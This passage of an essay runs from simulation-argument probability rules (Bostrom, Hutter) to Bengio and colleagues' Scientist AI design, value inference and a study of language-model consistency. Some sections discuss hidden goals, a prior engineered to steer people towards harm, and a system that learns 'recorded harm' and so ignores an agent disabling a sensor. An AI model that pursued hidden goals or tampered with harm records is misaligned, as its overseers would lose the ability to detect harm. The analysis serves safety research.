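Because N could be extremely large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost none of the mature ones run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone like us is simulated. He suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three, which would make the probability that we are simulated about one third.

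To get from the fraction of simulated people to the probability that you are one of them, Bostrom needs an indifference principle:

P( you are simulated | f_sim = *x* ) = *x*

Bostrom's indifference principle applies only if you have no information about whether you are more likely than other people to be simulated. He defends it with an example. If 30% of people have a certain sequence in their junk DNA, with no known effects, and you haven't had your DNA sequenced, you should be 30% confident that you have it. This holds even if the people who have it differ from you in many other ways.

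He also imagines everyone betting on whether they are simulated. If 99% of people are simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, 99% of them win.

### Charging for the address

Hutter (2010) suggests a different rule in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He argues that a theory of the universe isn't complete until it also specifies where the observer is, so he adds the length of a program that generates the world to the length of a second program that finds the observer in it and extracts what she sees. Among the pairs of programs that fit her observations so far, he chooses the one with the smallest total length.

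Without the second program, the best theory would be absurdly short. A tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete description of our universe. But to find our universe in the string, we would have to specify which pattern to look for, which takes as many bits as describing the universe directly.

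In an ordinary universe, an observer's address is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is tiny compared with the length of a program for known physics, which Hutter guesses would be around 20,000 bytes if written simply. He therefore thinks we can accept a huge universe in which we have no special place.

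The two rules can disagree completely about simulations. Suppose a large universe contains our original history and, on a planet near another star, a computer that has run 2²⁰ (about a million) exact copies of that history. Everyone in the original has a counterpart in each copy who sees the same things. The laws of the large universe are the same everywhere in it, so only the address differs between an original observer and their counterparts. The figure of 50 bits for reading the computer's memory is invented.

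| Part of the address | Original you | One simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Which star | 75 bits | 75 bits |
| Which planet | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Which run of the simulation | none | 20 bits |
| How to read the computer's memory as a world | none | 50 bits |
| Which person | 33 bits | 33 bits |
| Total | 111 bits | 181 bits |

Counting 2²⁰ simulated copies against one original gives odds of about a million to 1 that you are simulated. Hutter's rule selects the original, because its address is 70 bits shorter than a copy's. Adding up the copies' weights also favors the original. Each copy has 2⁻⁷⁰ times the original's weight, so all 2²⁰ together have 2⁻⁵⁰ times its weight, which makes the odds about a quadrillion to 1 that you are not simulated.

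The counting rule gives every person the same weight, however many bits it takes to locate her. Under the rule that gives less weight to people who take more bits to locate, the number of copies makes no difference. If the computer ran 2³⁰ copies instead of 2²⁰, specifying each copy's run would take 10 more bits, so each copy would have 1/1,024 of the weight, which exactly cancels the increase in their number. The answer therefore depends entirely on the 50 bits needed to read the memory.

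Those 50 bits could easily turn out differently. The simulators might keep a labelled file of what each person sees, and reading it might be simpler than working out what someone sees from the atoms in her brain. If that saved 80 bits, the copies together would be 30 bits ahead, and the odds would be about a billion to 1 that you are simulated. A description language with the memory format built in could have a similar effect. The same problem came up in many-worlds, where the code for finding a physicist's notebook could decide which theory was shorter.

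The larger universe might also have much simpler laws than ours. In an extreme example, a program that runs every possible program, and so simulates every computable universe, is far shorter than any program for known physics. But to find our universe in its output, we have to specify which program generates it, and Hutter shows that the total is slightly longer than a description of our universe alone. A simple world that simulates ours gives a shorter description only if our universe is unusually easy to find there, for instance because the simple world's inhabitants simulated ours first.

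### Even-handed between what?

Hutter's preference for short programs also comes from a kind of indifference. He assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some very large length. Universes generated by shorter programs are more probable because adding unused bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does. If the limit is 120 bits, a 100-bit program has 2²⁰ full-length versions and a 110-bit program has 2¹⁰, so the universe generated by the shorter program is 1,024 times as probable.

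Bostrom's principle spreads probability evenly over people, whereas Hutter's spreads it evenly over programs. The number of people in a given universe, unlike the number of programs that generate it, does not depend on the choice of machine. Two physicists who use different languages but agree that there are a million simulated copies for each original will both put the odds that they are simulated at a million to 1. In this respect the counting rule improves on description length.

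Counting observers works only after the two physicists have agreed on what exists. If they don't know whether anyone runs simulations, they also need a prior for that. Suppose they give a probability of one half to a universe with no simulations and one half to a universe with a million. Counting within the second universe then makes the total probability of being simulated about one half. Some people would also weight each universe in proportion to how many people in it could be you, which would raise the total to about 99.9998%. Neither physicist can find out by observation which answer is right, because she would see the same things in both universes.

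People who use the counting rule also have to decide whom to count. Suppose simulators simulate only the year 2026 and run it 1,000 times, with 8 billion people in each run. In the original history, 100 billion people live for 50 years each, by Bostrom's rough figures.

| What we count | Simulated to unsimulated | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Years of life | 1.6 to 1 | 61.5% |
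| Years of life in 2026 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik objects that Bostrom's work on such questions leaves the class of observers arbitrary and that the classes don't correspond to anything physically real. The choice of class therefore affects the counting rule much as the choice of machine affects description length, although people may find it easier to agree on a class than on a machine.

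In this example the last row seems best, since you know what year it is. *Are You a Sim?*, a critique of Bostrom's principle, argues that someone with specific information about whether she has a property should go by that information rather than by how common the property is. But if we use everything you know, we should count only people with exactly your memories. Simulators who invent their own version of 2026 would almost never produce such a person, and the fraction could fall to zero. Bostrom replies that the minds needn't be identical, as long as their differences don't bear on who is simulated.

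This difficulty disappears for exact copies, because every copy has your memories, but a smaller one remains. If the simulators run each simulation on two computers in step, in case one breaks down, it isn't clear whether they have created one copy of you or two. Counting also fails if there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, because the proportion who are simulated depends on the order in which you list them. It is half if you alternate between the two kinds, but two thirds if you list two simulated people for every unsimulated one. A rule that gives observers less weight the more information it takes to locate them still gives definite probabilities in an infinite universe, which is probably its greatest advantage.

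### Whether anyone could test the rules

The DNA example makes indifference look safer for exact simulations than it is. Geneticists can sequence people's DNA and check that someone who guesses from the overall percentage is right about as often as she expects, but nobody inside an exact simulation can make a similar check. The example supports indifference where people can check it, just as the success of simple theories supports simplicity for making predictions.

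The bets have the same problem, because nobody inside the simulation could ever settle them. Counting winners also treats every bettor equally, which a supporter of the other rule doesn't accept. Still, it is hard to be comfortable with a rule that would have a million people bet that they are the original when only one of them is. If you cared equally about all of them, you would want them to use the counting rule, whatever probability you gave to being any one of them.

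Even when a simulation stops being exact, an outside observer cannot test which rule for weighting observers is correct. Suppose everyone learns that at noon tomorrow the simulators will turn every simulated sky green. Someone who counts every copy equally is almost certain that she will see green, while someone who adds 50 bits of description length for the memory format is almost certain that she will see blue. At noon, a million simulated copies of her see green and the original sees blue. Both rules allow for this outcome, so it gives an outside observer no evidence for either. What one of these people sees can favour one rule over the other only if there was a real chance of her being one person instead of another, and nobody outside could measure that chance. When the simulation is exact, the copies and the original never see anything different, so the indifference principle remains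 a prior.

### Whether there is anything to know

One can avoid choosing a rule by saying that the question "am I simulated?" has no answer, although "what will I observe next?" does. The idealism that McQueen and Müller debate implies this, because on that view the number of computers running copies of a person does not affect what she is likely to experience next.

Someone who accepts an external world could say something similar about exact copies. If nothing you will experience depends on which copy you are, you have no practical need to know. Even Bostrom thinks that people who became convinced they were simulated should keep planning much as before, because studying the world they see in the ordinary way would still be the best way to learn how it works.

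He also considers simulators who shut a simulation down when it uses too many resources, or who reward people after they die. Those hypotheses make predictions, so they aren't observationally equivalent to an unsimulated world. Estimating how likely a shutdown is requires a probability that simulators who could cause one exist, and calling the question meaningless doesn't provide that probability.

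The view is also more convincing for some questions than for others. If the original and the copies all exist and have exactly your experiences, perhaps nothing makes you one of them rather than another. But whether a computer somewhere is running a copy of you depends on what the larger world contains, so that question seems to have an answer even if no one on Earth can find it.

Questions about other people are even harder to dismiss. Bostrom describes simulations with only one real mind, in which everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough to seem real. He isn't sure that anything could behave exactly like a person and have no experiences. He also calculates that most simulated people would live in these simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of them as complete ones. If such simulations are possible, a neighbour who breaks a leg raises the same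 problem as the dying fish.

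## What a predictive AI should answer when the data cannot decide

An AI system that reports probabilities will give one for whether a neighbour is really in pain, or whether an electron followed a single path, as readily as for tomorrow's weather. For the first two questions, the number may depend entirely on the system's prior. This matters for Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, because its whole purpose is to report Bayesian probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version and argues that it would be accurate and safe.

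The central part of the 2026 design is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives the example of the Predictor returning 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text as its writer might have. The Predictor would instead learn from records that a process called contextualization has sorted into two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a report that somebody made a claim. For example, the dataset would include a true record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, even though the claim is false. The claim becomes a latent statement, and the Predictor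 estimates its probability from all the records together. Another component, the Explainer, generates latent statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, these statements must include "X is true".

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it, so Scientist AI is still only a design.

### How close the answer gets, and to what

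Some statements are about things nobody can observe, such as what a person intended. Bengio and colleagues accept that the best anyone can usually do with these is to infer a probability, but they point out that a statement about this probability can be definite. Even if we never learn whether a suspect meant to kill, "the posterior probability that she meant to kill is below 30%" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false given the records, a prior and Bayes's rule. A system with enough computing power could get it right.

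Their Claim 4.18 uses this to interpret the Predictor's answers. Suppose that, with high probability, an answer Q differs from the exact posterior by at most δ. Then, with the same high probability,

if Q is between *l* + δ and *h* − δ, the posterior is between *l* and *h*

If δ is 2 percentage points, an answer between 12% and 28% means the posterior is between 10% and 30%. More computing power makes δ smaller.

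Claim 4.18 concerns how close an answer is to the posterior rather than to the truth. This is often good enough for questions about a suspect's intentions, because the evidence strongly shapes the posterior. But evidence does not change the probabilities of observationally equivalent theories relative to each other. In the earlier example, theory A had a probability of 99.9% in language 1 and 0.4% in language 2, and a Predictor trained with either language could satisfy the claim perfectly.

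Bengio and colleagues also require informative data, meaning records that eventually reveal everything observable facts could reveal about the causal structure of the world. But observable facts reveal nothing about which of A and B is true, so a dataset can fully meet this requirement without changing their odds.

All of this is consistent with what Bengio and colleagues mean by honesty. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the set of theories, not on any goal. They add that it can be mistaken if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Similarly, a witness is honest in this sense if she reports exactly what she believes, even if she believes it only because of how she was brought up.

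They want the prior to be broad and neutral, and suggest a description-length prior as an example. But whether such a prior is neutral between A and B depends on the description language, and they still don't choose one. They note that some causal models can't be distinguished. For example, an object's mass in kilograms could determine its mass in pounds, or the reverse. Their framework allows two models with the same meaning to be true together, but the system has to learn which models those are. Realists and verificationists disagree about whether many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics have the same meaning.

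### Contested claims

If a physicist writes that other worlds exist, the dataset records the fact that she wrote it, and "other worlds exist" becomes a latent statement. Bengio and colleagues use this distinction to answer the objection that their design takes sides in philosophy. People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that someone said "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will converge on the moral truth, and they limit their accuracy guarantees to claims that have a determinate truth value.

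This is a good way to store a contested claim, but it doesn't settle how to answer a question about one. To return a probability for "the electron followed a single path", the system has to treat it as a valid statement, which in this framework means one that describes a determinate property of the world. A verificationist might consider it invalid, like "Red is the best color", an example given by Bengio and colleagues. Someone has to decide whether the statement is valid before the system can give a number. If a statement is ambiguous, the number is also supposed to reflect its different readings, so a user who sees 40% can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording.

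Bengio and colleagues expect latent facts to explain the records better than opinions do. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain what many chemists wrote about it in different journals and languages. This argument is persuasive for chemistry, but A and B give the same probability to everything physicists will ever write, so neither explains the literature better than the other.

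### When the system withholds an answer

The system can also return the symbol "noprediction" instead of an answer. The Predictor always produces a number, and ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, determines whether to release it. The designers first specify a harmful event. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of this event if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount, the scaffold withholds it.

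In an example from LawZero, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a 55% probability, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing that number will lead to harm, so the user gets "noprediction" instead. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

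This rule withholds answers that could cause harm, not answers that the data fail to support. Telling a physicist that many-worlds has a probability of 99.9% would hurt nobody, so the scaffold would release the number even if it came entirely from the prior. Bengio and colleagues also advise, less formally, that the system abstain when uncertainty is large or when the records do little to fix a statement's meaning. But 99.9% doesn't look uncertain, and the Predictor may have calculated it almost exactly.

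### Whether a unique posterior leaves room for hidden goals

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a training objective with a single optimal solution, which they expect a system to come closer to with more computing power. This is part of their argument that the system won't develop goals of its own. If several answers were equally good by the standards of training, a system could learn to give whichever one served some other purpose, and having only one best answer rules this out. The 2026 version makes the single optimum a formal requirement, with a training loss that must be zero for the exact posterior and positive for everything else.

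When theories A and B are equivalent, only the prior can make the Predictor's best answer unique. No forecast depends on how the Predictor divides probability between A and B, so a loss that measured only how well it accounts for the records would be the same for every division, including one that makes a dangerous action look safe. Adding a prior to the objective leaves one best answer, but a different prior would have produced a different answer that fits the data equally well.

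Much of the argument holds even if the prior is arbitrary. If people fix the prior before training and the Predictor matches the resulting posterior, the Predictor has no freedom to pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases its answers. But whoever chooses the description language could still choose it to serve a goal. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior, and they say their theorems don't cover one engineered to steer people towards harm.

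They also discuss how the posterior might come to favour a theory in which a hidden malicious agent produces the data. They expect people who ask for explanations to notice this, and they expect the system to become more cautious, because such a theory predicts harm. That seems right, but a prior can also favour a theory that omits some real harm. The system then becomes less cautious, and its explanations look ordinary.

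A real network would never match the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a theorem about imperfect Predictors. They show that the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by a limit on how much training can increase such a fraction.

They argue that the fraction is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that these numbers are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

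When harm depends on which of two equivalent theories, A and B, is true, the mistakes are strongly correlated. All 10,000 judgements may depend on the odds between A and B, so changing the description language can reverse them all at once. The theorem does not account for this danger, because it uses the posterior itself to calculate the probability of harm.

### Harm that happened and harm that someone recorded

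An earlier example, from Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on preventing harm from AI agents, shows why this could matter in practice. An AI system learns about harm from labels in its data. Under one theory, the label is 1 when harm has occurred, and under another, it is 1 when someone or something has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same labels, so their odds stay at the prior value. Bengio and colleagues conclude we shouldn't expect the theory about real harm to win out naturally.

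If the recording fails, the data can distinguish the theories but will favour the wrong one. Suppose a machine burns a worker, a broken sensor logs nothing, and other records make the injury clear. If each theory gives a 99% probability to the label it predicts, the missing label multiplies the odds for "recorded" by 99. Odds of 1,024 to 1 for "occurred" would fall to about 10 to 1 after one such failure, and a second would make them about 10 to 1 for "recorded". A system that had learned the "recorded" theory would not flag an agent that disabled the sensor as a problem.

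These theories agree only while the recording works, so they are not fully observationally equivalent. People most need to know which one a system has learned during that period, because once the recording fails, the damage has begun. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, a system that gives that theory weight can try to avoid the first case of tampering.

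### Asking the most pessimistic credible theory

Bengio and colleagues turn this suggestion into a rule that starts by ranking the theories from most to least probable, given the data. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it, where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The rule then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives, and blocks the action if this exceeds a separate limit, C.

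In a strict case, theories A and B agree about every observation. They can still disagree about an action that might cause harm nobody will ever observe, with the chance of harm being 1% under A and 90% under B.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1,024 to 1 for A | 256 to 1 for B |
| Average probability of harm | 1.1% | 90% |
| Cautious rule, α = 1/100 | 1% | 90% |
| Cautious rule, α = 1/2,000 | 90% | 90% |

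With a limit of 5%, a system that uses the average would allow the action in language 1 and block it in language 2. The cautious rule removes this disagreement only if α is small enough. In language 1, B's probability is 1/1,025, so B stays on the list only if α is at most 1/1,025. If α is 1/100, the rule excludes B and gives a slightly lower estimate than the ordinary average.

The rule has a guarantee that holds even when the theories make the same predictions. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate will never be lower than the true theory's own estimate. But nobody knows the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. If A and B are the only possibilities and B is true, then in language 1, 95% confidence requires α to be below 1/20,500. If B's description instead takes 110 bits, giving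 it a prior of 2⁻¹¹⁰, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³⁵. The choice of language therefore affects how cautious the rule needs to be, as well as which theory comes first.

The same paper gives a simpler rule, which picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Here it would pick B only if A were less than 90 times as probable as B. Like Proposition 3.1, the rule's guarantee requires all the theories to be distinct as probability distributions, so it doesn't apply to A and B.

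### An exploding slot machine

To see what an agent loses by being cautious, Bengio and colleagues simulated one playing a slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and the actual reward varies randomly around this average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and learns from each reward. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the safety rule blocks every arm.

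The experiment ran 10,000 games with each of several safety rules. When α was close to 1, the cautious rule rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

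With large values of α, the rule usually overestimated the chance of an explosion across all actions, but usually underestimated it for actions whose true chance was 50%. Even a rule that used the true theory didn't keep the agent safe when the limit C was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% risk of an explosion.

The experiment doesn't include the hard case, because explosions are visible. Two hidden lists can be observationally equivalent, for instance if they differ only on a feature that none of the arms has. Such lists predict the same rewards, and therefore the same explosions, so the agent doesn't need to know which list is right. The agent can also become less cautious as it learns, whereas with A and B, more data would never give it a reason to stop worrying about B.

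Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They mention a possible solution in which a mentor shows the agent harmless behaviour. This could help, but people would have to assume that the mentor's own actions cause no unobservable harm, since no observation can show this.

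Blocking an action isn't always safe. The 2026 design measures harm against a baseline of giving no answer, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where giving no answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

A system meant to prevent harm needs to know what people value, and here too, some rival theories predict exactly the same behaviour. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) treats a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the product of her values and her planning, meaning the way she turns values into actions.

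Suppose Maria always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and be good at getting what she wants, she may prefer coffee and always act against her preferences, or she may have no preference and act purely out of habit. With a suitable account of how she plans, each theory can predict everything she will ever do. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour, and if she always acts against her preferences, she will say she likes tea.

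Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't separate a person's values from her planning by observing her behaviour alone. They also showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both her values and her planning adds only a few bits to the description, and a theory that she acts purely from habit doesn't need to describe values. The sensible account, in which people have values but often make mistakes in pursuing them, may be longer than either, because it has to describe the mistakes. They conclude that we need assumptions about values which we can't get from observation.

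Scientist AI faces this difficulty too. Bengio and colleagues expect a statement such as "Maria prefers tea" to acquire its ordinary meaning in training, because a twisted meaning would conflict with paraphrases, translations and related claims, and would take more bits to describe. That should eliminate most twisted meanings. But a complete reversal of values and planning wouldn't conflict with any of the records, so only its few extra bits would count against it. If it took 10 extra bits, the ordinary meaning would be 1,024 times as probable, but that ratio depends on the description language.

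### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether the action in the strict case will cause unobserved harm. The system could answer in at least four ways.

| Type of answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| One number | 1.1% |
| A range | Between 1% and 90%, depending on the prior |
| Named priors | 1.1% with language 1, 90% with language 2 |
| Abstention | No answer |

A single number is the easiest answer to use, and a program that has to allow or block an action needs something like it. But the number doesn't show how much it depends on the prior.

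The range works like the identified set in the tram survey. It is useful here because both theories limit the harm. If the system also included a theory that makes harm certain and one that makes it impossible, the range would be 0% to 100% for almost every action.

Scientist AI could probably give the user more information by naming the prior behind each answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, a claim about the size of a posterior is a mathematical claim, which the system could in principle evaluate. They are discussing the system's own prior, but the posterior from any other fully specified prior is just as definite. A user could therefore ask, "With language 2, is the probability of harm above 50%?" and get an answer that more computing power would improve. However, someone has to write out each prior in full, and the system has to approximate a separate posterior for each one.

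Abstention avoids false precision, but it also withholds conclusions that both theories support, such as that the chance of harm is at least 1%. It also needs a cut-off, or the system would have to decline to say how old the Earth is. Users could not tell from a single "noprediction" symbol whether an answer is dangerous or the data can't determine it, so the system would need a separate symbol for each.

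When the answer is for a person, it seems best for the AI to name the priors and give the range of answers they produce. For an automatic safety check, the designers have to turn that range into one decision. Any rule they use will favour some priors over others, but they can at least publish it.

### Why nobody can score the answer

Forecasters learn from being wrong. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the Predictor gives rain a 5% chance, its penalty is 0.0025 on a dry day and 0.9025 on a wet one. When the true chance is *p*, a forecast of *q* has an average penalty of

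*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*²

The expected penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster who wants a low penalty should report the probability she believes. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

Calculating the penalty requires knowing what happened. If an action may have caused harm that no one can observe, there is no 0 or 1 to put into the formula, so an answer of 1.1% can't score better or worse than one of 90%. Scoring the system on related observations doesn't help, because A and B make the same predictions about those. Checking whether 1% of the events it gave a 1% chance happened doesn't help either, because nobody can count the ones that did. A system could pass this check on a million weather forecasts and still use either language for questions about A and B.

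One could score the system against the verdicts of an expert panel on whether harm occurred. The system would then learn to predict the verdicts rather than the harm itself, which is the same problem as with recorded harm. The panel would also have to rely on its own prior.

Researchers could also calculate the posterior exactly in a small artificial world and compare the system's answers with it. This would be a worthwhile check of whether the system applies a given prior correctly, but it would not show whether the prior is good.

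### Whether the probabilities fit together

Even without outcomes, researchers can check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. In October 2026, Potash did this in *Latent Coherence* with seven current language models, none of which had the training that Scientist AI would have.

In one of the test questions, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge which kind each one is from its track record. For this question, the correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

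0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, so that a model couldn't see its other answers. He then compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied, and measured the gap in log-odds, using natural logarithms instead of bits. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from inconsistencies that persisted across wordings.

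| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The two columns use different kinds of average over different sets of questions, so the second can be larger than the first. Persistent inconsistency was statistically clear for only four models: GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking GLM 5.3 several times and averaging its answers would remove much of its inconsistency, but this wouldn't work for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models did very well when the question stated every number and the calculation was simple. They did worst when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims.

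In every model, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors. This is useful because one can measure the gap without knowing the right answer. Part of the connection is automatic, though, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Longer reasoning didn't make the answers to a given question more consistent. The comparisons rest on 90 questions, and the models ran at different reasoning settings, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much.

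Every question in the test has a correct probability, because Potash generated the sources and faults from known numbers. Often the question also states the prior, for instance that 65% of sources are careful. Consistency is a weaker test when nobody has supplied the prior. In the strict case, a system that uses language 1 would answer 1.1% and one that uses language 2 would answer 90%. Each answer is consistent with the system's own probabilities for A and B, so both systems would have a gap of zero. Yet their answers are about 6.7 apart on the scale used to measure the gap, roughly 18 times the average gap of the least consistent model in the test.

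Researchers could still learn from asking models about electron paths or simulated neighbours in several wordings. If a model's answers changed with the wording, users would know not to rely on any single answer. Consistent answers would show that the model had a stable prior, but not where the prior came from or why anyone else should share it.
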